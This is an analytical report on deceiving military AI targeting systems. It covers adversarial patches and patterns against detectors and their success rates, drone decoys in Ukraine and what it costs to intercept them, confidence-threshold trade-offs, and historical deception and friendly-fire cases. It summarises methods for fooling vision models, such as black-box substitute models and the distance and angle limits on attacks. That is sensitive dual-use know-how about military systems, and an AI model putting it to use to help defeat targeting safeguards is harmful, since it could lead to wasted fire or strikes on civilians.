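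Laboratory results are a poor guide to which patterns will transfer to a finished product. Wang and colleagues tested printed patterns for hiding road signs on four popular car models, in 30 combinations of pattern, sign and car. The patterns never worked in 28 combinations. In the other two, both with the same car, they worked every time. One of those two used a pattern from a method that had transferred less than 20% of the time in its original paper. The method with the best published rate, about 90%, failed on every car.

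An adversary unsure which patterns will work could try them on the real system and keep those that do. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 94 attacks, describes a method for attackers who can't see inside a model. They give it inputs, record the labels or confidence scores, and use these to build a substitute model that behaves similarly. But a military system doesn't show its output to adversaries, so unless they capture a working copy, they can observe only the deployer's actions.

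This lack of feedback is probably a bigger problem for an adversary hiding real targets than for one creating false ones. If a missile hits a lorry with a pattern on it, the adversary has good reason to think the pattern worked. If the lorry isn't attacked, the detector may have ignored it, a reviewer may have rejected the report, or no drone may have flown past. An adversary hiding a tank never gets clear evidence of success, because a tank that survives may not have been in front of a camera.

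The deployer also decides how close its cameras come and from which side. Zhao and colleagues found with their stop-sign posters that making a detector see a nonexistent object works best from nearby and straight ahead, so distance is a serious obstacle to false targets. But a false target may need to fool the system from only one view, unlike an attack that hides an object, which has to work from every view.

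Wang and colleagues tested Zhao and colleagues' patterns outdoors, at up to 30 metres, on six detectors the patterns weren't designed for. Frame by frame, hiding a sign had a 39% success rate, higher than the rate for making a detector see a sign that wasn't there. After allowing for cars' memory of detected signs, the researchers estimated success rates of 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for creating a false one.

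Finally, an adversary may not know when the deployer has updated its software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a deployer that notices an attack needs days to weeks to develop a software update in response and hours to install it. An unexpected update is more dangerous for an adversary hiding a tank, who could lose it, than for one using a false target, which would only stop attracting attention. But false targets are more likely to prompt an update, because each false report that the deployer recognises gives it an example for retraining the model, while hiding attacks are meant to go unnoticed.

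### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Almost all recent tests on aerial, thermal and radar images measure evasion, so they provide little direct evidence about false targets. They do show how distance, angle and materials limit an adversary.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports tests of printed patches on and around cars, filmed from about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector. From 40 metres, patches on the roof reduced the detector's average score for the car to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. From 60 metres, the score fell to between 21% and 75%. Printed patterns can therefore affect an aerial detector from further away than RAND's desert test suggested, at least when the attacker knows the model.

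Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, were less successful. In simulated pictures from almost directly above, their decal fooled a pixel-labelling model 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. It had almost no effect on detectors that draw boxes, and a decal of the same size with no adversarial pattern produced between half and nine-tenths of its apparent success against them. APRICOT had no such comparison, so the same could be true of its kites and doughnuts.

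The researchers then printed the decal and photographed it on toy vehicles, at distances scaled to match the simulation. The decal didn't hide the vehicle in any of the 21 photographs within the simulated range. With so few photographs, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%, so the test doesn't rule out the 12% that the simulation predicted.

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects give off, so printed colour patterns can't simply be reused against them, as *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) lists earlier attacks that used small bulbs, heated clothing and insulating materials, mostly to hide pedestrians from detectors. According to *AdvDyn* (2026), existing thermal attacks mainly suppress or alter an object's heat, and they become much less effective when the background changes, such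 as from a street to woodland. A false thermal target might be easier to make, since a heated decoy needs no adversarial pattern.

Attacks on radar recognition have mostly been tested only on computers. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) distorts the finished image, so an adversary would need access to that image. *SAIPAS* (2025) instead simulates physical changes to the object. Its attack fooled a recognition model 99.2% of the time when the researchers knew the radar's viewing angles in advance, but 37.0% of the time when they had prepared it using views 90 degrees apart. The paper largely leaves attacks on unknown models to future work. The radar experiment with attenuation patches produced false alarms only as a side effect.

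None of these studies set out to measure how often a physical object makes a detector report a military target that isn't there. The most direct field evidence on false detections still comes from APRICOT, which used phone cameras, household objects and detectors that are now at least seven years old.

### Overrated or under-tested?

Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the real-world threat from adversarial examples may be overstated. They argue that an attack is worth worrying about only if the adversary has no easier way to get the same result. To defeat a stop-sign detector, for example, someone could knock down the sign. By this standard, an adversarial pattern that creates a false tank would have to do better than a dummy tank. Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had selected their best examples.

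Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article for NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, writes that the military industry underestimated adversarial attacks for some time. Even if such attacks are rare in everyday life, an enemy in wartime has the time, motive and ability to develop them. Armed forces also want to use AI in enemy-held areas, where the enemy has the most control over what the sensors record. Alhajjar's example of an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly combat vehicles for the enemy's is hypothetical, and the actual attacks in the article are on civilian systems.

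The case that the threat is overrated is strongest for small printed patterns viewed from high altitude, which RAND tested. It is weaker for sentry guns and small attack drones, which may be close enough for a pattern to fill much of the picture. APRICOT's 64 photographs of large patches suggest that this could make a big difference, but they are divided among three sets of patches and are too few to show how big.

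Average success rates can also mask a serious weakness in one product. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the average across all 30 combinations was under 7%, yet two of the patterns hid the stop sign from one car every time. If a military detector could be fooled as reliably into seeing a false target, every weapon using the same software could share that weakness, even if the attack rarely worked on other detectors.

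## What does an adversary gain when the other side fires at nothing?

A cheap dummy may be enough for an adversary who wants the deployer to waste its fire. The adversary doesn't need an adversarial pattern that works from every angle. The deployer loses ammunition on the dummy, and its analysts and weapon crews lose time they could have spent on real targets. If this happens often, the deployer may also stop trusting its targeting system and withdraw it. Kwik calls false positives of this kind agnostic.

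The best evidence on wasted ammunition and attention comes from the war in Ukraine. It concerns radars, pilots and drone crews, and nobody has shown that the decoys there fooled an AI model.

### Foam drones over Ukraine

Since 2024, Russia has mixed decoys into its attacks with Shaheds, Iranian-designed drones that explode on their targets. The two main decoys are the Gerbera, made of foam and plywood, and the Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source, as Édouard Maurin explains in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The lens gives a small drone the radar echo of a much larger one. Ukrainian military intelligence found no warhead in the Parodiya, according to Glavnoe's *Even Russian decoy drones contain Western electronics* (2024).

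The same agency estimated that about half of the more than 2,000 drones Russia launched in October 2024 were decoys. A year later, Ukraine's air force spokesman put the share at about 40%, as Ukrinform reported in *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) also gives about 40% for the last three months of 2025, but it relies on official Ukrainian counts for those months, so it doesn't independently confirm the spokesman's figure. Many of the nightly counts of armed drones are round numbers, such as 300 or 400, so they are probably estimates.

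The share of decoys seems to have fallen since then, although their number has not. In October 2026, Russia launched 6,473 Shaheds of all kinds, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). The air force counted more than 8,740 drones of all types that month. If the two counts cover the same attacks, about 2,300 drones, or a quarter, were not Shaheds, and most of those were Gerberas and Parodiyas. For comparison, Anokhin's figures give 2,066 decoys for December 2025. The share fell because Russia was also launching thousands of jet-powered Shaheds.

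Some Gerberas are also armed, so Ukrainian air-defence crews have to treat them all as dangerous. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists Gerberas with the attack drones and calls only the Parodiya a decoy. *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026) reports Ukrainian military intelligence findings that a new version, the Gerbera-2, carries a 25-kilogram warhead. A crew that reports an armed Gerbera as a threat is correct, and the presence of a few armed ones can make the unarmed ones more effective as decoys.

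### What it costs to shoot one down

A Patriot interceptor missile costs over $3 million and a NASAMS missile slightly over $1 million, according to CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*. Estimates of what the decoys cost vary more. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000. *Shahed is evolving threat that will keep haunting Ukraine*, an opinion article by Sutea, an analyst at a group that invests in Ukrainian defence technology, puts either decoy at about $10,000.

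Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones, which ram other drones or explode beside them. One model, the Sting, costs about $2,500, according to Just Security. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) puts the general price at $3,000 to $5,000 and the success rate at over 60%, attributing the claim to President Zelensky.

The table compares the cost of destroying a decoy with the cost of the decoy. At a success rate of 60%, a crew needs on average 1.7 interceptor drones to destroy one target. The missile figures are based on one shot always being enough.

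| Weapon | Cost per decoy destroyed | Multiple of a $2,500 decoy | Multiple of a $10,000 decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3,000,000 | 1,200 | 300 |
| NASAMS missile | $1,000,000 | 400 | 100 |
| Interceptor drone at $5,000 | $8,300 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Interceptor drone at $2,500 | $4,200 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

When Ukraine fires a missile at a Gerbera decoy, it spends at least a hundred times what the decoy cost Russia. When it uses an interceptor drone instead, the two sides spend similar amounts, and which side spends less depends on which estimate of the Gerbera's price is right.

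That success rate may be too high. Air Force Times also reports that interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or roughly one for every four sorties. If every sortie used up a $5,000 interceptor, each interception cost about $21,000, more than twice the higher price of a decoy. The cost would be lower if crews recovered some interceptors. Even $21,000 is less than 1% of the price of a Patriot missile.

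The Patriot figures are a worst case, and Ukraine has good reason not to fire Patriots at foam drones, because it has too few. Just Security reports that Lockheed Martin produced about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. Frontliner counts more than 100 Russian ballistic missiles a month, which Ukraine needs Patriots to stop. If a crew does fire one at a decoy, losing the chance to intercept a ballistic missile matters more than the money. At the prices above, all the decoys Russia launched in December 2025 cost between $5 million and $21 million, as much as two to seven Patriot missiles.

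Cheap interceptors had given Ukraine the upper hand by late spring 2026 (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026, *A war of drones*). Russia then turned to jet-powered Shaheds, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. These can fly at up to 600 km/h, too fast for most interceptor drones. In October, Ukraine stopped 66% of the jets and 89% of the ordinary Shaheds. By late November, it was stopping 77% of the jets and 91% of all other drones, including decoys (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). By 6 December, it was stopping about 80% of the jets (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

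The jets change the cost calculation because they force Ukraine to use faster interceptors, aircraft and missiles again. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* (2025) had already warned that even a well-priced interceptor drone needs to be used alongside other weapons that can hit targets at other speeds and altitudes. But a propeller-driven Gerbera is too slow to pass for a jet, so a crew that can measure its speed needn't use scarcer weapons against it.

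It is harder to show that the decoys help armed drones get through. Anokhin found that the largest attacks, which usually contain the most decoys, had the lowest hit rates. On the night of 26 December 2025, for example, Russia launched 519 drones, about 300 of them armed, and scored 25 hits. In attacks with 100 to 200 drones a day, 40% to 50% of all drones hit something. This comparison is biased against the decoys, because the large attacks often went deep into Ukraine, while the smaller ones included many targets near the front. Anokhin also thinks the large attacks are mainly meant to exhaust the air defences so that Russia's missiles get through, and drone hit counts don't measure that benefit.

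### Time and attention

Ukraine now has enough interceptor drones for slow targets. Air Force Times reports that front-line units received more than 1,500 a day in December 2025 and January 2026, while Anokhin counts an average of 166 Russian launches a day in December. But each interception still needs a radar track and a pilot, who usually steers by hand. A pilot chasing a Gerbera can't chase a Shahed at the same time. Phoenix, who commands one of the most effective Ukrainian interceptor units, named radar as the main shortage.

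Gerberas can also locate air-defence positions and record where other drones hit, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, cited by Perepechko in *Russian fake drones "Gerbers" have foreign parts*. A crew that fires at one may reveal its own position, as Blue's gunners did in the Chinese exercise.

Human reviewers who rely on an AI system to sort images could face the same shortage of attention. Suppose the system reports 25 possible targets a day, of which 20 are real, and the reviewers have time to check 50. They check everything and find all 20. The adversary then puts out dummies that add 75 false reports a day. The system still reports all 20 real targets, but the reviewers can now check only half of the 100 reports. If they can't tell which reports are more promising, they will find about 10 of the real targets.

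### Mannequins, balloons and a visible launcher

Several reports from late 2026 describe new Russian dummies on the ground. Some commentators connect them with AI, but the evidence for this connection is much weaker than the evidence that the dummies exist.

In November, the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage of mannequins in military gear beside roads in occupied Ukraine. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) explains that the mannequins imitate the small teams that shoot at Ukrainian drones. The channel's analysts thought they were "likely" an attempt to counter drones that find and attack targets on their own. The footage doesn't show a drone attacking one. Ukrainian drones had been hunting the real teams since at least May, so Russia would have had a reason to put out mannequins even if people were flying every drone.

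Russia has also imported about €110 million worth of full-size inflatable aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and other equipment, mostly from China, under customs codes for plastic sheeting. These decoys are meant to lure Ukrainian drones away from real vehicles. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, writes that they can imitate heat and radio emissions and deceive radar, so they might fool even a deployer who checks one sensor against another. The import figures don't show how many Ukrainian weapons the decoys have drawn.

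The clearest account of a dummy's purpose involves no AI. Defense Express (2026) reports in *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy Kozerog launcher that Russian troops had left in plain view. When Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the weapon responsible. The Russians hope that the operators will find the dummy first and stop looking, while the real weapon sits nearby under much better camouflage. In another case, Russian troops disguised a damaged tank as the one that had just fired. The brigade recognized both decoys, so these cases show that Russian troops use the method but not how often it works.

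Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk, has seen a deception work on people. In January 2025, he pretended over the radio to be calling from a trench that the Russians might have captured. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner leaving a bunker to check the trench. Maurin has since founded a company that sells decoys, and argues that armies should aim deception at the whole automated chain from sensor to decision. This argument would help his business, but he writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result".

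### Kosovo, 1999

NATO's air war over Kosovo shows how badly an attacker can misjudge what it has hit. For 78 days, NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces, mostly from above 15,000 feet (4,600 metres) to stay out of reach of air defences. The Yugoslav army's decoys included artillery pieces made of logs on old truck wheels, and a fake bridge of plastic sheeting that NATO bombed repeatedly. People chose and checked the targets, so the case is only an analogy for attacks on military AI.

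In June 1999, General Henry Shelton, the most senior US officer, gave the first damage estimates. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, lowered them in September after a review. In 2000, John Barry and Evan Thomas reported in Newsweek that US Air Force investigators had searched the sites and found far fewer wrecks.

| Equipment | Shelton, June 1999 | Clark, September 1999 | Wrecks found, according to Newsweek |
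|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | about 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | up to 450 | 389 | 20 |

The investigators found evidence for only 58 of the 744 strikes NATO had listed as confirmed. The Pentagon stood by Clark's figures, which also drew on cockpit video, satellite pictures and other records, and pointed out that the Yugoslav army could have removed wrecks before the investigators arrived. Decoys explain only part of the gap, because some bombs missed and several pilots sometimes reported hitting the same vehicle.

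The first claim for tanks was almost 30% too high even by Clark's figures, and more than eight times the wreck count. An attacker who mistakes a burning dummy for a tank wastes a bomb and underestimates the enemy's strength. The Ukrainian teams who tend dummy air-defence systems after a strike are trying to cause this second error.

### The threshold dilemma

A deployer who is wasting ammunition on dummies can set the detector to report only detections with higher confidence. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work in an area with 100 real launchers and 100 dummies. The last column assumes that the deployer has 90 missiles, fires them at random among the reported targets, and destroys whatever it fires at.

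| Threshold | Real launchers reported | Dummies reported | Real launchers missed | Precision | Real launchers destroyed with 90 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95 | 80 | 5 | 54% | 49 |
| 0.70 | 85 | 60 | 15 | 59% | 53 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 67% | 60 |
| 0.97 | 35 | 14 | 65 | 71% | 35 |

If the deployer raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.97, it wastes at most 14 missiles instead of 80, but it misses 65 real launchers instead of 5. With 175 missiles, it would do best at 0.50 and destroy 95 launchers. With 90 missiles, it does best at 0.90, where it has just enough to fire at everything the detector reports. A deployer that is short of ammunition therefore has reason to set a higher threshold, and the adversary gains again because more of its real launchers escape.

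This assumes that dummies tend to score lower than real launchers. If the adversary makes dummies that score just as high, raising the threshold removes real and false targets in equal proportion, and half of the shots are wasted at any setting. If adversarial inputs outscore real launchers, raising the threshold would remove the real launchers first.

Cheaper ammunition eases the dilemma. In purely financial terms, a shot is worth taking if

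p × h × D > c

where p is the probability that the target is real, h is the probability that the shot destroys it, D is the damage the target would otherwise do, and c is the price of the shot. Suppose an armed drone would do $4 million of damage. A $3 million missile that never misses is worth firing only if the target is at least 75% likely to be armed. With the mix of late 2025, when about 60% of the drones were armed, it would not be worth firing at a drone that the crew couldn't identify. A $5,000 interceptor drone that hits 60% of the time is worth launching even if only one target in 400 is armed. Ukraine can afford to chase nearly every Gerbera with interceptor drones, as long as it has the pilots.

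The calculation includes the price of a wasted shot but not the lives it can take. A missile drawn into a village by a dummy can kill people there, which also raises the question of who is liable.

### Retraining on known decoys

Decoys lose value once the other side knows them. Maurin expects a new imitation to work best the first time a system encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will label it as a fake. In RAND's radar test, retraining almost cancelled the effect of the reflectors. RAND estimates that a software update takes days to weeks, so a new decoy's advantage may not last long.

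The deployer needs correctly labelled examples, though, which are easier to get for some decoys than others. Investigators can take apart Gerberas that come down on Ukrainian territory, but they can't inspect a dummy tank behind Russian lines. If the deployer records the dummy's destruction as a real kill, as NATO may have done many times in Kosovo, retraining on that record would teach the model that the dummy is a tank.

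Retraining also works only if the sensor records some difference between the decoy and the real object. If a radar model receives only the strength of an echo, and a Luneburg lens gives the decoy the same echo strength as the real object, more examples won't help. A camera might show the difference, but the deployer first has to get it close enough.

The adversary can respond to retraining by changing the decoy or arming it. A model retrained to dismiss every Gerbera would also dismiss the Gerbera-2, which carries a warhead, turning a false positive into a false negative. Sutea writes that a growing share of the decoys carry small warheads, which makes it impossible to tell decoy from threat in real time. If so, it may be most useful to train the model to flag Gerberas for a cheap interceptor rather than dismiss them.

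Maurin thinks that even a decoy the system rejects may first use up some of an analyst's attention or the classifier's capacity, but calls this a hypothesis too.

### When the deployer stops trusting the system

If false reports continue, the deployer may withdraw the system. The evidence for this gain is weaker than for the others, because Alpha's withdrawal of its sentry guns is fictional and RAND's scenario in which false reports lead reviewers to ignore their AI is hypothetical.

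People set unreliable automation aside even when nobody has attacked it. Phoenix told Air Force Times that the unit's pilots mostly fly by hand because, with AI features, "sometimes they just aren't working". People can also stop responding to correct warnings. Frontliner writes that few Ukrainian civilians still react to air-raid alerts for Shaheds, and the Armed Forces of Ukraine have had to ask the public not to ignore them. The drones are real, but most don't hit anything near the person who hears the siren.

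Switching the system off may hurt the deployer more than the false reports did. In the example with the overworked reviewers, only 20 of the system's 100 daily reports were correct after the adversary put out its dummies, but the reviewers were still finding about 10 real targets a day with it. If they would find only five by searching the images themselves, switching it off would halve their results. The deployer could instead keep the system to point reviewers to places worth a second look, or turn it off only where it has found many dummies.

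An adversary can't easily both drain the deployer's ammunition and get the system withdrawn. Draining ammunition works only while the deployer believes the system's reports, so the dummies must be convincing and the deployer must not discover too many of them. But the deployer has to find out how often the system is wrong before it will withdraw it. Once the system is withdrawn, the adversary will draw less wasted fire, and the people who replace the system may be harder to fool.

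## Have forces been deceived into striking civilians or their own side?

As of early December 2026, no adversarial input has been publicly confirmed to have caused a strike on civilians or friendly troops. The published examples are hypothetical. Kwik imagines an enemy who makes an autonomous weapon classify handbags as rifles near a busy market, so that it fires at shoppers instead of soldiers. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, imagines an enemy putting a radar on a school.

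AI systems have played a part in strikes that killed civilians, but without any known deception. In July 2026, a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system selected and hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three people, according to OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026). Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an article for the monitoring group Airwars, describes an earlier case in the Syrian village of Barisha. In 2019, US special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi when a computer-vision model from the Pentagon's Project Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters killed two farm workers on their way home from an olive press. A third lost his right arm. The model had correctly detected a vehicle, but people mistook it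 for a threat, and there is no sign that anybody had disguised it to cause that mistake.

The lack of a confirmed case doesn't prove that none has happened. Shabibi notes that the number of US strikes in which Maven's algorithms helped is still classified. An adversary with a pattern that works has good reason to keep it secret and use it again, and investigators who don't suspect deception may record its effects as a malfunction. But it may also be that no such attack has happened. RAND judged in 2022 that many of the attacks researchers had proposed were of questionable real-world relevance.

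In the closest real cases, people deceived other people, or air-defence crews mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy. These cases show how a false report can get past the checks before a strike, but not how easily an adversary could fool a machine-learning model.

### False reports about the flying bombs

Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London in June 1944. A V-1 flew on a fixed course for a distance the launch crew had set, then dived. To correct the distance, the crews needed to know where earlier bombs had landed. German intelligence asked its agents in Britain for the times and places of impacts, not knowing that MI5, the British security service, controlled those agents.

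The crews were aiming at Tower Bridge, but on average their bombs landed a few miles short, in south London. R. V. Jones, a physicist in British air intelligence, suggested how the agents could stop the crews from correcting the error. Suppose one bomb hit Dulwich, in the south, at three o'clock, and another hit a street in the north-west at five. An agent would describe the damage in the north-west, which German aircraft might later photograph, but say it happened at three. The Germans knew which bomb should have arrived at three, so they would conclude the bomb had flown too far and shorten the range.

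The Germans could check the agents' reports because they had fitted some V-1s with radio transmitters and plotted where the signals stopped. The plots correctly showed the bombs falling short, but Jones recounts in his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978) that the Germans trusted the agents and concluded that something was wrong with the plots. He also writes that his own parents lived in the area where he was trying to keep the bombs falling.

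V-1s killed about 6,000 people in Britain. Nobody knows how many of them would have survived without the false reports, or how many other people the reports saved. The bombs were already falling short, so the deception may only have discouraged the Germans from correcting their aim. Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, objected to the policy because it meant choosing which Londoners would be in danger.

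Kwik presumes that the British wanted to protect military targets, but their main purpose was to keep the bombs away from the more crowded centre. The Germans meant to hit London and did, so the false reports misled them about where the bombs landed, not about what they were attacking. The case still resembles an agnostic false positive in one respect, because the deceiver accepted that its own civilians would die as long as the fire went somewhere else.

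### Azizabad, 2008

In 2008, US-led forces attacked the Afghan village of Azizabad, allegedly after being lied to about who was there. The trouble started at an airfield in western Afghanistan, where ArmorGroup, a security firm with a Pentagon subcontract, began paying two local warlords to supply guards in 2007. Both warlords were on the payroll of US intelligence, according to a USA Today investigation quoted in RallyPoint's *Inside the U.S. military's raid against its own security guards*. They fought over the weapons and money that ArmorGroup was handing out.

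On 22 August 2008, air strikes meant for Taliban insurgents destroyed several houses in Azizabad. Guards who worked for the airfield's contractor were among the people attacked. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Private Security in Afghanistan* examined allegations that Afghan employees of ArmorGroup had misled the US military with false information. An Afghan court later convicted one of the company's key informants, whom the committee calls Mr. Pink, of espionage.

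A court in Herat also sentenced Mohammad Nader to death for giving US-led troops "wrong information" about insurgents, according to *Afghan sentenced to death over killer US air strikes*. Nader and Mr. Pink are probably the same person.

At least two checks seem to have failed. American intelligence relied on sources who were in a violent feud and could gain from an attack on a rival. A second source from the same faction would have been little help. Some of the troops never received a warning that civilians lived in Azizabad, so they had less reason to question their information.

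The number of dead is still disputed. The Afghan government and the United Nations counted about 90 civilians, many of them children, while the US military counted 33 civilians and 22 militants. It is also unclear how much the false information mattered. The judges who convicted Nader in a court of first instance believed he had lied, but their verdict does not establish that the raid would have been cancelled without him. USA Today describes wider breakdowns in US intelligence that led up to the attack.

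The strikes caused a rift between Kabul and Washington. Kwik expects an adversary to seek this kind of political damage by making civilians look like targets, but an informant pursuing a local feud may not have wanted it. The Taliban could benefit from the rift even if they hadn't deceived anyone.

### Galkayo, 2016

Puntland and Galmudug are neighbouring regions of Somalia. In 2016, forces from both were fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab, but had also clashed with each other several times. Puntland's forces worked with American advisers and could ask for US air support.

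On 26 September, armed men in seven pickup trucks with mounted guns parked near a hamlet about 20 km east of Galkayo airport. According to Puntland sources cited in *US Strike on Galmudug Soldiers fuels clan tensions between Puntland and Galmudug* (2016), Puntland forces had watched the group with help from US drones and had reportedly recognised its leader as an al-Shabaab explosives expert. A US official gave the Washington Post a slightly different account, which Airwars quotes. The official said that the group had looked like al-Shabaab in American surveillance imagery, and that Puntland's forces went to investigate. American advisers accompanied them until they were close to the group.

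Early on 28 September, in poor visibility, the patrol came under fire and asked for help. An American drone attacked the group, whose men belonged to Galmudug's forces. A survivor told the Post that small aircraft had hovered overhead, "sounding like flies", before one fired three missiles.

US Africa Command (AFRICOM) first announced that it had killed nine al-Shabaab fighters. A day after the strike, it dismissed reports that it had hit the wrong people. In November, it acknowledged that the dead were local militia, and counted 10 killed and 3 wounded (*U.S. Africa Command completes assessment on Galcayo strike*, 2016). Galmudug's security minister, Osman Issa, said 22 people had died. Some Somali officials said the dead included civilians, but AFRICOM found no civilian casualties.

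Issa told Reuters that "Puntland misinformed the United States", according to Citizen Digital's *U.S accused of killing 22 in misdirected Somalia air strike*. The published American assessment neither confirms nor rejects this. It states only that US forces acted on Puntland's request and their own assessment of the situation, and that the strike was lawful because the militia had attacked an American partner.

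Puntland had a motive to lie, and the supposed recognition of a known al-Shabaab leader would have made a lie more convincing. But if the US official's account is correct, American analysts already suspected the group before the patrol set out. The gunfire seemed to confirm their suspicion. It was weak evidence of al-Shabaab membership, though, because a Galmudug unit had its own reasons to shoot at armed men from Puntland approaching in the dark. Puntland's forces could therefore have caused the strike just by moving towards their rivals with American drones overhead, whether or not they lied. The drones and the patrol weren't really independent checks, because both could show that armed men were present but not which side they belonged to.

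A similar accusation followed a raid by US and Somali forces the next year. According to Airwars, the Somali lawmaker Dahir Amin Jesow said that the dead were farmers who had armed themselves against a rival clan, and that the rivals might have reported them as insurgents. Neither accusation has been proved. No AI targeting system could have caused the Galkayo strike, since Maven's models did not arrive in Somalia until December 2017, according to Shabibi.

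If the accusations about Azizabad and Galkayo are true, the Americans were deceived by their own informants and partners, not by their enemies. These informants and partners knew what the Americans were looking for, so they only had to say that their rivals fit the description and didn't need to disguise anything.

### The Il-20 off the Syrian coast

On 17 September 2018, four Israeli F-16s attacked a target near Latakia, on the Syrian coast. Syrian air defences fired back with an S-200, a Soviet-designed missile system, and hit a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft that was returning to its base. All 15 people on board died. Russia was Syria's ally, so this was fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

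Russia's defence ministry blamed Israel for two reasons. It said that the Israeli pilots had used the Il-20 as cover, which exposed the larger, slower aircraft to Syrian fire. It also said that Israel had warned Russia only about a minute in advance, too late to move the Il-20 to safety, and had given a misleading location for the attack. On this account, Israel gave the Russians false information and made it harder for the Syrians to tell what they were seeing.

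Israel rejected the blame. Its military said its jets were already back in Israeli airspace when Syria launched the missile, and that Syrian crews had fired without making sure no Russian aircraft were nearby. President Vladimir Putin initially spoke of a chain of tragic accidents, a milder response than his defence ministry's accusation.

Both governments had reasons to blame someone else, and neither side's radar data establishes what the Israeli pilots intended. They seem unlikely to have wanted the Il-20 shot down, because Israel had little to gain. Russia responded to the shootdown by sending Syria more modern S-300 missiles, which Israel had spent years trying to prevent. If the pilots did hide behind the Il-20, they would have been trying to avoid being hit, and turning it into a false target would have been a side effect.

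The Syrian crews' failure to recognise an ally's aircraft is easier to establish. A week later, Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that Syrian command posts would receive control systems that let them identify Russian aircraft, which they evidently couldn't do reliably before.

### Why friendly aircraft look hostile

Armed forces try to prevent such mistakes with identification friend or foe (IFF), an exchange of coded radio signals. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) explains how it works on fighter jets. When the radar detects an aircraft, the IFF system automatically sends it a signal, and a transponder on that aircraft returns a coded reply. Western forces change the codes at set times, so a copied reply soon stops working.

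Despite its name, IFF can identify only friends. A correct reply shows that an aircraft is friendly, but one that doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile. Its transponder may be broken or have the wrong codes, or it may belong to an ally that uses a different system. Standard procedure in Western air forces is therefore to look at the aircraft before firing if they can't identify it any other way.

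How dangerous a missing reply is depends on what else is in the air. If there are F friendly aircraft and E enemy ones, and a share f of the friendly aircraft fail to reply, then the share of silent aircraft that are friendly is

f × F / (f × F + E)

An enemy can make fratricide more likely just by attacking, without deceiving anyone. Suppose 2 of 100 friendly aircraft fail to reply to an identification signal, and no enemy aircraft manages to reply correctly. On a quiet day with one enemy aircraft in the area, two of the three silent aircraft are friendly, and a crew that has learned this will hesitate to fire. During a raid by 98 drones, only two of the 100 silent aircraft are friendly. A crew that fires at every silent aircraft will then be right 98% of the time but will still shoot down both friendly ones.

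An adversary trying to cause fratricide could block the reply that identifies an aircraft as friendly, instead of forging a hostile signal. The crew deciding whether to fire would then have to judge the aircraft by its speed, course and appearance.

Automated judgements of that kind can also fail without deception. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Inquiries found failures on both sides, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The Tornado's transponder failed to identify it as friendly, and the Patriot crew apparently lacked enough training and a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shot.

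A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's software had used the Tornado's flight path to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The software used fixed criteria instead of a learned model, and they were too broad. The crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy jet that had been mistaken for an Iraqi missile, killing its pilot.

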